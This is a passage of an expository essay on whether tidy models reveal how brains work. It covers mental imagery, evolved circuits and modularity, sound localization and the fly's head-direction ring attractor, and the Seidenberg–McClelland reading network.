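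Cooper and Podgorny ran a similar experiment with polygons that had between 6 and 24 points, and found that the number of points didn't affect how quickly people recognised them. Anderson wasn't convinced, because the shapes people had to reject were distorted polygons, and the complicated ones had more points out of place. People could therefore have noticed the distortion while remembering a smaller share of the shape. A system that processes many items at once could also be equally fast on simple and complex shapes until it ran out of capacity. To use response times as evidence about the format of mental images, researchers need independent evidence about the system that processes them.

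Anderson also considered simplicity and efficiency, which favored different models. A single abstract format for both words and pictures is simpler, since one set of psychological laws can cover everything. But efficient computer systems tend to have several formats. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists, and its successor INTERLISP added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some purposes. This suggested to Anderson that the mind has three formats, for visual, verbal and abstract information. Both arguments sound reasonable, yet they support different models even before anyone has run an experiment. Simplicity is therefore only one of the standards of convenience a theorist could use to choose a model.

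He concluded that behaviour alone would never reveal the format and that only decisive evidence from the brain could. He would have accepted a grid of data on the brain's surface that matched a picture of the imagined object, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would find one.

The brain does contain something like that grid for vision. In the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, neighbouring patches of tissue respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people who were imagining objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Larger imagined objects shifted activity along this map in roughly the same direction as larger visible objects would.

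A scan can't establish that mental imagery uses the map, but the effects of surgery are stronger evidence. In 1992, Martha Farah and colleagues reported tests of a patient before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, each of which maps half of the visual field. They asked her how close she could get to an imagined object before it overflowed her mind's eye, a measure Kosslyn had invented to test his model. After the operation her images were narrower but not noticeably shorter, as we'd expect if she had lost half of the display. A sceptic could reply that she had since learned what the world looks like with half a visual field, and was imagining it that way.

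Later evidence is less favourable to a display in the early visual cortex. In 2021, Alfredo Spagna and colleagues pooled many brain-imaging studies of imagery and found consistent activity in a region of the left temporal lobe, but not in the early visual cortex. Pylyshyn argues that even if all the reported results were correct, they wouldn't show that mental images are pictures laid out in the cortex. He is right that activity in a map isn't enough, because the processes that read the map would also have to use its layout, as the mind's eye does in Kosslyn's model.

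Results from people with aphantasia, who report that they can't form visual images at all, suggest another way to interpret the original experiment. In 2024, Kay, Keogh and Pearson gave people with aphantasia mental rotation tasks, including one with block shapes like those used in 1971. The participants with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than other people, and their response times rose in a straight line with the angle, as other people's did. More of them said they had reasoned about the parts of the object instead of turning it as a whole.

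So the straight line, which seemed to be direct evidence that people turn a mental picture, also occurs in people who say they have no picture to turn. This is close to a real case of behavioural equivalence, although the groups differed in speed and accuracy. The result doesn't show that people with aphantasia lack picture-like representations, because they are reporting only what they experience. In 2025, Chang and colleagues could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. But unlike in people with ordinary imagery, these patterns of activity didn't resemble the ones that occurred when the same people looked at the pictures.

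### Thirty-two cells and two tones

Behaviour doesn't single out a design, and this matters because nature, according to the philosopher István Berkeley, doesn't select designs the way theorists do. His *Connectionism Reconsidered* compares a person and a pocket calculator multiplying the same numbers. The person uses the method they learned at school. The calculator, by his account, uses an older method that is easier to build into digital circuits. To multiply 13 by 24, it keeps halving the first number, ignoring remainders, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1. It keeps doubling the second to get 24, 48, 96 and 192. It then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones, and 24 + 96 + 192 is 312. Each method suits the conditions that led to it, and studying the calculator would teach us little about how the person multiplies.

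Natural selection can only modify what already exists. Berkeley's example, taken from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, is the giant panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone. He expects brains to contain similar makeshift structures. He thinks researchers are poorly prepared to guess what these are, because programming and logic courses teach students to look for elegant solutions and penalise clumsy ones.

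We can't rerun the evolution of the brain to see whether he is right, but the engineer Adrian Thompson ran a small-scale equivalent in electronics. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson used artificial evolution to configure a chip made up of an array of identical cells, each able to perform simple logical operations and connect to its four neighbours. Software could rewire the whole array in an instant. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the array, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what those cells did and how they connected.

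The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The waves last about 100,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond, and many people told him the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of sound, and scored it on how much its average output differed between the tones. The computer kept the best string and made 49 new ones by mixing pieces of two parents, chosen mainly from the higher scorers, and flipping a few bits at random. Then it repeated the process. The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500, the output looked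 right on an oscilloscope apart from occasional spikes, and by about generation 4,100 the spikes were gone. Thompson studied the best circuit of generation 5,000.

To find out which cells in the evolved circuit mattered, Thompson fixed cells' outputs at constant values, keeping every change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were left unfixed. Some of these had no path through wires or other cells to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one cell severely disrupted the circuit even though its output was connected to nothing. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

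The circuit diagram would be the natural transparent model of this chip, but it leaves out part of the mechanism. Engineers later redrew the circuit as a diagram of logic gates and worked out how some sections produce a steady output. But neither a simulation of the diagram nor a copy made from separate small chips could tell the tones apart. The circuit's timing depended on some physical property of the original chip that the engineers never fully identified.

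Thompson explains why nobody would have designed such a circuit. An engineer who wanted to exploit every physical effect would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. That is impractical, so engineers divide a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. They accept these limits, which make the structure readable, because they couldn't design anything without them. Artificial evolution doesn't need the limits because it only measures how well the whole circuit performs.

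The circuit was delicate, though. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range of the laboratory during the experiment, but not when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cold evening. When he moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to work perfectly again. Brains have to cope with fevers, injuries and differences between individuals, so selection may eliminate designs that depend on such fine details. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, but a circuit that worked under all those conditions could still be hard to understand.

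### The case for separable parts

The best reply to this is that building systems out of parts has evolutionary advantages that have nothing to do with anyone's convenience. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the classic argument in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, they have to put down what they are working on, and it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on the unfinished watch. Hora joins ten parts into a stable unit, ten of those into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only his work on the current unit.

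Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a piece. Tempus will almost never get through 1,000 steps undisturbed, so he needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten pieces, and each takes him about 10.6 steps on average, so he needs fewer than 1,200. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long, but on these assumptions the figure is closer to 2,000.

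Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms, and that those found in nature therefore tend to be "nearly decomposable", with strong interactions within each part and only weak ones between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, we can nearly ignore the rest of the building, and over a longer period we need only the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

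The parable doesn't fit natural selection exactly. A species doesn't fall apart when it is interrupted, because every generation consists of complete, working animals. Thompson's search never lost its progress either, because it always kept the best circuit so far.

Marr's argument avoids this problem. His principle of modular design, which he defends in *Vision*, is that a large computation should consist of parts that are as independent as the task allows. Otherwise, a small improvement to one part causes problems in many others, and several compensating changes have to be made at the same time. Marr says this makes a system hard to improve, whether by a human designer or by evolution. If so, one of engineers' main reasons for keeping parts separate also applies to nature. He also had evidence from human vision. People can see depth in pairs of random-dot patterns that contain no recognisable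 objects, so at least some of stereo vision can work without object recognition.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested such ideas in simulations by evolving small logic circuits and neural networks. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits came out tangled, much like Thompson's. When the goal kept switching between tasks that combined the same sub-problems in different ways, the circuits developed a separate module for each sub-problem and could adapt to a switch within a few generations. If the tasks had no sub-problems in common, changing the goal didn't have this effect.

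In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that networks can evolve to be modular without a changing goal. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a simple artificial eye. They selected some networks only for how well they did the task, and others also for having few, short connections. The second group became more modular, performed better and adapted more quickly to new tasks.

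Thompson's experiment had neither of these pressures, because he never changed the task and did not penalise extra wires. Animals face both. Their problems share sub-problems, such as finding different kinds of food with the same eyes and legs, and their nerve fibres take up space and use energy. His circuit is therefore a poor guide to how tangled we should expect brains to be. It does refute the idea that any process that reliably produces working systems must also produce readable ones, so premise 4 needs better support than that idea.

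A further reason for caution is Simon's point that if some complex systems are not nearly decomposable, we may largely fail to observe or understand them. The systems scientists have explained would then be mostly modular, even if many others were not, because modular systems are easier to explain.

Modularity is also of limited help to a theorist. Separate parts can be studied separately, but each may still work in a way that nobody would think of. Marr and Poggio were probably right that stereo vision is a fairly independent process, but their 1976 algorithm for it was the wrong one. In the simulations, the modules matched the sub-problems that the experimenters had built into the tasks. We have no such list of sub-problems for the brain, and the ones that seem natural to a theorist may not be the ones that mattered to our ancestors.

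A design's convenience can still be a good reason to test it first. Kosslyn's display made it easy to predict that images would overflow at a certain size and that losing half of the display would make them narrower. A vaguer theory would not have led anyone to measure the width of a patient's images before and after surgery. How much we should believe in the display depends on how such tests turn out and on whether rival theories predicted the same results. A clear model is useful even when it fails because, as Anderson pointed out, behaviour that refutes it also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions.

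## Locating sounds and keeping a heading: two tidy circuit models checked against brains

Theories of small circuits are easier to check than theories about the format of mental images, which nobody can inspect directly. A theorist can say which cells a circuit should contain, how they should connect and when each should fire, and biologists can look for them. They have done this for a circuit that locates sounds and for one that keeps track of which way an animal is facing. In both cases, theorists proposed the circuit decades before anyone could test it properly.

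### From a delay to a direction

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. Hartmann (1999), in *How We Localize Sound*, treats the head as a sphere and gives the delay between the ears, for low-pitched sounds, as

delay = (3a/c) × sin θ

Here a is the radius of the head, c is the speed of sound, and θ is the angle between the source and straight ahead. For a head with a radius of 8.75 centimetres and a sound speed of 344 metres per second, 3a/c is about 763 microseconds (millionths of a second). For a source 30 degrees to the left, sin θ is 0.5 and the delay is about 380 microseconds. The formula slightly overstates the largest delays, which Auditory Neuroscience's *Spatial Hearing* puts at about 700 microseconds in real ears.

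People can notice when a sound source in front of them moves by one or two degrees. One degree changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other by only 13 microseconds, while a single nerve impulse lasts about 1,000. In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for nerve impulses to measure such short times.

In his model, each ear sends impulses along a nerve fibre, and the two fibres run in opposite directions past the same row of cells, with a branch to each cell. The fibres act as delay lines, since an impulse takes longer to reach cells farther along. The cells are coincidence detectors, which respond strongly only when impulses from both ears arrive together. If the source is straight ahead, the impulses start at the same time and meet in the middle of the row. If it is on the left, the impulses from the left ear start earlier and get farther along the row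 before they meet those from the right. The position of the most active cell therefore gives the direction of the sound.

The distances are realistic. Brown's *Lec 20*, a 2013 university lecture, gives a speed of about 10 metres per second for thick, insulated nerve fibres. At that speed, a signal travels 3.8 millimetres in 380 microseconds. Moving along the row lengthens one path and shortens the other by the same amount, so the busiest cell would be only 1.9 millimetres from the middle.

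We can also write the model as an equation. Let L(t) and R(t) be the rates at which impulses leave the left and right ears at time t. A cell that receives the left signal τ later than the right one, because its left path is longer, detects about

N(τ) = w ∫ L(t − τ) R(t) dt

coincidences, where w is how close together two impulses must be to count. N is largest when the delayed left signal rises and falls in step with the right one, which happens when τ equals the delay between the ears. So the row turns a comparison of two signals into a position. A later stage of the brain only has to find the busiest cell, and the direction is explicit in the sense used earlier.

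Pure tones leave the delay ambiguous because every wave looks the same. At 5,000 hertz a wave lasts 200 microseconds, so if the true delay is 50 microseconds, the signals also match at −150 and 250. At 4,000 hertz a wave lasts 250 microseconds, and the signals match at −200, 50 and 300. Only 50 appears in both lists. The University of St Andrews' *Auditory Localization by ITD Analysis* explains that a sound with many frequencies removes the ambiguity, because only the cells for the true direction respond at all of them.

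### The owl's delay lines

Barn owls can catch prey in complete darkness by sound. In 1988, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi examined the nucleus laminaris, the part of the owl's brainstem where signals from the two ears first meet. Fibres carrying signals from one ear enter it from above, and those from the other ear enter from below. Recording from inside these fibres, Carr and Konishi found that impulses arrived steadily later the farther they travelled into the nucleus, and that the range of delays was comparable to the range an owl's head produces between the two ears.

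Researchers measured the delays inside the owl's circuit and found the opposed fibres that Jeffress had drawn. This is much stronger evidence for his model than matching the owl's accuracy would be. Other researchers have found delay lines in the chicken. The University of St Andrews tutorial calls the evidence strong in birds but more debatable in mammals.

### Gerbils and guinea pigs

In mammals, the signals first meet in the medial superior olive, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Hartmann wrote in 1999 that cats have circuits of just this kind. Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002) noted that some researchers found the cat evidence less convincing, and described new recordings that fitted the model badly.

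David McAlpine and colleagues published recordings from guinea pigs in 2001. In a full Jeffress map, the cells that respond to any given pitch should have many different preferred delays, so that together they cover every direction. In the guinea pigs, each cell's preferred delay depended largely on its pitch and was roughly an eighth of the duration of one wave. That is 250 microseconds at 500 hertz and 500 microseconds at 250 hertz, which is longer than any delay a guinea pig's small head can produce.

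Antje Brand and colleagues then recorded from two dozen cells in the medial superior olive of gerbils, and 20 responded strongly to the delay between the ears. With a tone near 1,000 hertz, one of these cells fired most when the sound reached the ear farther from the cell 200 microseconds before the nearer ear. Like this one, most of the cells responded best to delays that a gerbil never hears outside a laboratory.

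The medial superior olive receives inhibitory signals as well as the excitatory ones in Jeffress's model. To find out what sets a cell's preferred delay, Brand and colleagues blocked the inhibition with strychnine. The preferred delay moved towards zero in all five cells they tested. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition tunes these cells, so the length of the fibres can't be the whole explanation.

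A cell can help locate a sound even if its preferred delay lies just outside the natural range. Its firing hardly changes near its peak and changes fastest on the slope, which falls within the range. Cells on one side of the brain would then fire more as a sound moved to the right, and cells on the other side would fire more as it moved to the left. The brain could work out the direction by comparing the total firing on each side, without a map.

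The gerbil experiment doesn't establish that the brain does this, because it showed what tunes the cells but not how later stages use their activity. Physics Today also reports two objections. Doug Fitzpatrick and colleagues showed in a model that inhibition could replace long delay lines, so the strychnine result is compatible with a map. Shigeyuki Kuwada pointed out that in most other mammals, especially those with larger heads, preferred delays fall within the natural range. McAlpine replied that most of those studies had not determined how preferred delay depends on pitch.

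### Why head size and pitch matter

In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered an explanation for the difference between species. They calculated which set of preferred delays would let a population of cells signal direction most precisely, given the size of the head and the pitch of the sound. For small heads and low pitches, the best arrangement was two groups of cells with preferred delays outside the natural range, as in the gerbil. For large heads or high pitches, it was an even spread of preferred delays across the range, as Jeffress had proposed. For a human head, the best arrangement changed from two groups to an even spread at around 400 hertz.

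A simplified calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the firing of each group follows a cosine wave as the delay d changes, with the two peaks an eighth of a wave on either side of zero. Subtracting one group's firing from the other's leaves a quantity proportional to

sin(2πfd)

where f is the frequency. This grows with the delay until d reaches a quarter of a wave, 1/(4f), and then falls again. Beyond that point, two directions give the same difference and the subtraction can't tell them apart.

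A gerbil's largest natural delay is roughly 130 microseconds, so subtraction works up to about 1,900 hertz. A human's is 700 microseconds, which lowers the limit to about 360 hertz. A barn owl's delays reach about 200 microseconds, which gives a limit of 1,250 hertz. But the owl locates its prey from sounds of several thousand hertz, so it needs something more like a map.

This argument is better than the one from convenience, because natural selection rewards accurate hearing. But evolution may not produce the best code, and the calculation depends on what we assume about the cells and the sounds.

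Dan Goodman and colleagues challenged those assumptions in 2013. According to AudiologyOnline's *Researchers Turn Current Sound-Localization Theories 'On Their Ear'*, they found that with realistic sounds, both the busiest cell and the comparison of two totals indicate direction poorly. Accurate localization requires the whole pattern of activity, including differences between cells that are lost when their activity is combined into two totals. They also pointed out that people who lose half of the brain can still locate sounds on one side, which is hard to explain if the brain has to compare the two halves.

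Later experiments have not settled the matter. In 2015, Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside gerbil cells and traced a delay to the coincidence detectors themselves, whose response to new signals depended on the signals they had just received. In 2019, Antje Ihlefeld and colleagues tested people with quiet and loud sounds. Turning down the volume shouldn't change which cell is busiest, but it should shrink the difference between two totals. If the brain compares totals, quiet sounds should therefore seem closer to the middle. They did, which favours a comparison of totals, although we can't tell from this which cells take part.

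Coincidence detection has held up in mammals in a modified form, but the delay lines and the map are in doubt. Brown says that only a handful of studies have recorded from the medial superior olive, and that they show no clear map. He adds that fibre-tracing studies found a delay line for one ear at most, and that more recent ones suggest there may be none. The cells are very hard to reach, and some of the disagreement persists because there is so little data.

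### A ring that remembers a heading

People can usually keep track of which way they are facing when they turn slowly with their eyes closed. Many animals have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal faces a particular way. The ring attractor is a model of how these cells could store a heading in the dark and update it when the animal turns.

We can picture the cells in a circle, ordered by preferred heading. Each cell excites those with similar headings and inhibits the rest, so a single peak of activity, called the bump, sustains itself and suppresses other peaks. The centre of the bump marks the heading. When the animal turns, two further rings of cells, one for each direction of turn, move the bump around the circle.

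The bump behaves like a marble in a circular groove. If the groove is level, the marble stays where we leave it and moves along the groove at the slightest push, but it rolls back if we push it up the side. Theorists expected that a ring would need many cells to act like a level groove, and that a small ring would have dips into which the bump would drift.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found an exception. When the animal isn't turning, the input h_j of each cell in their model follows

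τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k)] r_k + c

The model has N cells, each with a preferred heading θ. The firing rate of cell k is r_k, which equals h_k when h_k is positive and is zero otherwise. J_I is negative and inhibits every cell equally, J_E sets the strength of the connections that depend on heading, c is a constant input, and τ sets how fast the cells respond.

Take four cells, for north, east, south and west, and suppose only north and east are active. The balance between them gives the heading. If north fires at 6 and east at 2, for example, the animal is facing about 18 degrees east of north. Call the difference between them D. When we subtract one cell's equation from the other's, most of the terms cancel and leave

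τ dD/dt = (J_E/4 − 1) D

If J_E is exactly 4, D never changes, so these two cells can hold any heading between north and east. The other three pairs of neighbours cover the rest of the circle.

If J_E is 1% too high, D grows. With a τ of 100 milliseconds, it doubles from 4 to 8 in about 7 seconds. By then the east cell is silent and the remembered heading has drifted to due north. If J_E is too low, D shrinks and the heading drifts towards north-east. Four cells can therefore keep a heading, which theorists thought required many cells, but only with very precise tuning. Noorman and colleagues show that a ring of N cells has N − 3 ideal values of J_E, and that larger rings tolerate more noise and bigger errors around a given value.

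### A physical ring in the fly

The circle in the model shows how the cells are connected, and the cells themselves could be anywhere. In mammals, they are scattered over several brain regions. In fruit flies, however, the compass cells' branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from these cells and saw a bump of activity travel round the doughnut as the fly turned.

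Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list what these recordings have in common with a ring attractor. The bump persisted when there was nothing to see. When two visual cues competed, it locked onto one and only occasionally switched to the other. When a cue moved, the bump slid or jumped to follow it.

The recordings alone could not rule out that the compass cells only display a heading stored elsewhere in the brain. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this in 2017 by using light to activate compass cells at a chosen place on the ring (described in Singer, 2017, *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*). This replaced the fly's own bump with an artificial one, which the circuit then maintained and moved as usual. If the cells were only a display, we would expect the original bump to return once the light was off.

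*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified cells that signal the fly's turning speed and move the bump in darkness, as theorists had proposed the extra rings would do. An electron microscope study, *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor*, then confirmed the core parts of the model in the wiring. It also found features that nobody had predicted, such as feedback connections between branches that both send and receive signals.

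### Too few cells and uneven wiring

The fly's ring is far smaller than the ones theorists usually assumed. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) models the circuit with 155 cells from one fly, including the 47 main compass cells and 42 inhibitory cells. Several compass cells share each preferred heading, so the ring has fewer distinct positions than compass cells.

If such a small ring had dips, the bump should drift to the same few headings whenever the fly stopped, get stuck during slow turns, and move unevenly during fast ones. Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in flies walking on a floating ball in darkness and found no clear sign of any of them. In several flies, the bump usually stayed close to where it was when the fly stopped, sometimes for several seconds.

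Precise tuning could keep the bump steady, but Noorman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fly relies on it. Their model leaves out many details, such as the cells' electrical properties, which could also steady the bump. If the fly does need precise tuning, it might develop it through learning. In simulations, a simple learning rule can adjust the connections by using what the animal sees to correct its sense of heading.

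The second assumption is symmetry. In the textbook ring, every cell has the same connections as its neighbour, shifted by one place. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* compares this ideal with the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. The pattern is visible in the table of connections only when the cells are sorted by type and, within each type, by preferred heading. Even then, the real connections are less even than the ideal ones.

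Some of this unevenness may be harmless. Suppose the ideal model has one cell that makes ten connections to a neighbour, while the fly has two cells with identical activity that make seven and three. The wiring looks lopsided, but the neighbour receives the same total input. Several fly connectomes contain duplicated cells that seem to fit this idea.

Other results suggest that small differences matter a lot, at least in models. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained simulated networks, based on the wiring of four flies, to hold a heading. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees, and 31 of those met the paper's criteria for a ring attractor. In the networks tested for robustness, making every connection 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

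Moving a trained network's settings to another fly's wiring gave a typical error between 82 and 92 degrees, about the same as the 90 expected from guessing. Training with noise made networks more robust but less precise. With moderate noise, the typical error on a network's own wiring rose from 0.6 to 11.7 degrees, while the error after weakening every connection by 5% fell from 67 to 25 degrees.

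A real fly's connections presumably change by more than 1% as it ages and its temperature changes. If so, the fly either corrects its tuning continually or depends on something these models lack. Yad and Nabila also analysed recordings from flies and found that the real compass isn't perfect either, since it drifts gradually in darkness.

The wiring diagram alone can't settle the question. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* compares the fly's real wiring with two kinds of shuffled wiring, across many plausible values for unmeasured cell properties. The real wiring tracked turns better for just under half of those values, worse for fewer than a tenth, and about equally well for the rest. The measured wiring is also uncertain. Yad and Nabila found that using different software to detect the connections in one fly changed its apparent wiring by about 80% as much as switching between the two most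 similar flies.

Details that the textbook ring leaves out also affect how well a compass works. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the corresponding circuits of the fruit fly and the locust. Both can work as ring attractors, but the fly's circuit responds faster to turns because its pattern of inhibition is different, and the locust's tolerates more noise because it has extra feedback connections.

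In Marr's terms, the ring attractor is right about the fly's representation and algorithm but wrong about parts of the machinery. We can use the textbook version to predict where the bump will go after a turn, but not how much damage the circuit can withstand. Jeffress's model is close to correct at both levels in the owl. If mammals compare two totals, though, the model is wrong about their representation, and someone who relied on it would look in the medial superior olive for a map that doesn't exist.

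## A reading network and a microprocessor: systems known in every detail and still not understood

The textbook ring attractor leaves out most of what biologists know about the fly's compass cells. To predict how the compass copes with damage, a modeller could restore the details one at a time until the simulation matched the fly cell for cell, but the simulation would then be about as hard to understand as the fly. This problem is called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who simulated the workings of a firm in the early 1960s. John Dutton and William Starbuck later gave the usual statement of it, that a model becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete and realistic.

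A complete copy is still useful because we can stop it, run it again and break its parts, which is hard to do with a fly. Two cases let us check whether that much access leads to understanding. One is a network that learned to read words aloud, and its makers could look up the strength of every connection. The other is a microprocessor, which engineers already understand, so we can compare an investigator's findings with the right answer.

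### Two routes from print to speech

English spelling is only partly regular. "Mint", "hint" and "tint" rhyme, but "pint" doesn't rhyme with them, and "have" doesn't rhyme with "gave" and "save". In the dual-route model, which the psychologist Max Coltheart set out in 1978, people have two mechanisms for pronouncing written words. One looks up the whole word in a mental store, and the other converts letters to sounds by rules. Readers need the store for "pint", because the rules would make it rhyme with "mint". They need the rules for an invented word such as "mave", which isn't in the store.

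This model is transparent because we can point to the store and the rules, and work out what should happen if either one fails. Someone who lost the store would still read "mave" but rhyme "pint" with "mint". Someone who lost the rules would still read "pint" but get stuck on "mave". Neuropsychologists have described patients who come close to each pattern.

*A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989) describes a network that has no store of words and no pronunciation rules. It has 400 spelling units, 200 hidden units, and 460 sound units. The spelling units connect to the hidden units, which connect to the sound units and back to the spelling units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next group, the network has 252,000 connections.

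The program splits each word into overlapping groups of three characters, so "make" becomes _ma, mak, ake and ke_, where the underscore marks the edge of the word. Each spelling unit has three lists of ten characters, chosen almost at random. The unit turns on if the word contains a triple whose first, second and third characters are on the first, second and third lists respectively. Each triple turns on about 20 units, and no unit stands for a particular letter or word. The sound units also code triples, such as a vowel followed by a fricative and a stop, which occurs in both "post" and "soft".

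Each hidden unit adds up what it receives:

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i

Here a_j is the activity of spelling unit j, w_ij is the strength of its connection to hidden unit i, and b_i is a constant. The hidden unit's own activity is

a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−net_i))

which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The sound units then do the same calculation with the activity of the hidden units.

The connections start out random. On each trial, the program presents a word, compares the output with the correct pattern, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the sum of the squared differences between the two. The training set had 2,897 entries, nearly all of them one-syllable words. Common words came up more often, from about 230 times for "the" to about 14 for the rarest, and training took about 150,000 trials.

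### What the network got right

After training, the output was closest to the correct pronunciation for all but 77 words, or 2.7%. The check compared each output only with pronunciations that differed from the correct one in a single sound, so it may have missed some errors. Many of the errors were sensible, such as reading "plaid" as "played" or giving "spook" the vowel of "book", and children and some patients make errors of this kind. Another 14 of the 77 occurred because the experimenters had entered the wrong pronunciation. For example, they had coded "jays" with an "s" sound at the end, but the network produced the correct "z", which it had learned from words such as "days".

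The network calculates its answer in a single pass, so it has no response times to compare with people's. Seidenberg and McClelland instead used the error remaining in its output, assuming that a clearer output would let speech begin sooner. One unit of error corresponds to roughly 10 milliseconds. The assumption is reasonable, but they added it to the network rather than deriving it from the network's behavior.

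Given that assumption, the network reproduced the well-known finding that irregular spelling slows people down mainly when the word is rare. In one experiment, people took 540 milliseconds to start saying common regular words such as "nine" and 541 for common exceptions such as "lose". For rare words, they took 556 milliseconds when the word was regular, like "mode", and 583 when it was an exception, like "deaf". Across 14 such comparisons from eight experiments, the extra time people needed for exceptions correlated at 0.915 with the network's extra error.

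The network also helped explain a disputed finding. In 1979, Robert Glushko reported that people hesitate over regular words that look like an exception, as "gave" looks like "have". Later experiments often found little or no such delay. Glushko's list repeated the same endings with different pronunciations, as in "cone", "gone" and "done", so words his participants had just read may have slowed them down. Earlier words can't affect the network this way because its connections don't change during testing. In one experiment, people had been 17 milliseconds slower on words like "gave". On the same words, the network's difference in error corresponded to a delay of about 1 millisecond, which suggests that the list caused most of people's delay.

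Invented words were harder for the network. Its preferred pronunciation of "mave" rhymed with "gave", as most people's would, but its errors were larger for words like "mave" than for words like "pame", which have no exception among their neighbours. People are also slower on the first kind. The simple dual-route model doesn't predict this, since its rules apply equally well to both. But these tests measured only which words were harder. In 1990, Derek Besner and colleagues checked whether the network pronounced invented words correctly. It got only a little over half right, while skilled readers get about nine in ten, and this part of the task is easy for a system with explicit rules.

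### McCloskey's objection

Seidenberg and McClelland could inspect everything in their network, and they tried to find out how it pronounced "pint". The word activated 22 hidden units, 11 of which "mint" also activated. They then switched off individual units. When they switched off one that "pint" activated and "mint" didn't, the error for the correct pronunciation rose from 6.64 to 12.78, while the error for the pronunciation that rhymes with "mint" fell from 34.6 to 25.4. That unit apparently helped the network produce the irregular pronunciation. Another unit mattered mostly for the spelling, and a third affected both spelling and sound. Some units had fairly specific roles, but many contributed in ways that fit no simple description.

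McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that networks like this are neither theories nor simulations of theories. When a psychologist programs the dual-route model, the program's steps come from the theory, so its successes and failures are evidence about the theory. With a trained network, the psychologist chooses the input code, the number of units and the learning procedure, and training sets the connections. Nobody has specified how the finished network gets from "pint" to its pronunciation. Its success may be due to something the psychologist believes about reading or to an incidental choice, such as having 200 hidden units.

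McCloskey compared networks to animal models. A scientist who studies memory in rats treats the rat as another system to explain, not as a theory of human memory. The rat is useful because it may resemble people in the relevant way and because scientists can do experiments on it that they couldn't do on people. A network is even easier to experiment on, but the scientist still needs a theory of how the network reads, and then evidence that people read in the same way.

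In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg accepted that researchers can use networks merely to implement a theory they already have, but he thought connectionism could also supply a small set of principles that apply in many domains. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, sets out Seidenberg's distinction between descriptive theories, which researchers build around their experimental data, and explanatory theories, which rely on a few concepts with independent support. On this view, the theory of reading is a set of claims rather than the list of 252,000 connection strengths. The claims include, for instance, that people have no separate store of words, that a single mechanism handles regular words, exceptions and invented words, and that frequency and regularity affect reading for related reasons.

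We can test Seidenberg's reply by trying to derive one of the network's results without running the network. Take a sound unit that ought to be fully on. Training on the word itself raises the unit's total input, say to 4 for a common word and 2 for a rare one. Training on similar words adds 1 if they have the same pronunciation and subtracts 1 if they don't. Putting these totals into the S-shaped curve gives the amount by which the unit falls short of full activity:

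| | Total input | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Common, regular | 5 | 0.007 |
| Common, exception | 3 | 0.047 |
| Rare, regular | 3 | 0.047 |
| Rare, exception | 1 | 0.269 |

Being an exception lowers the output by 0.04 for a common word and by 0.22 for a rare one. The total changes by the same amount for both words, but the curve flattens near the top, so the common word's output falls less. People's response times show the same pattern. These numbers are invented, but David Plaut, working with Seidenberg, McClelland and Karalyn Patterson, published a fuller analysis along these lines in 1996. So the network did lead to a readable theory, but only after researchers worked out how to explain its behavior.

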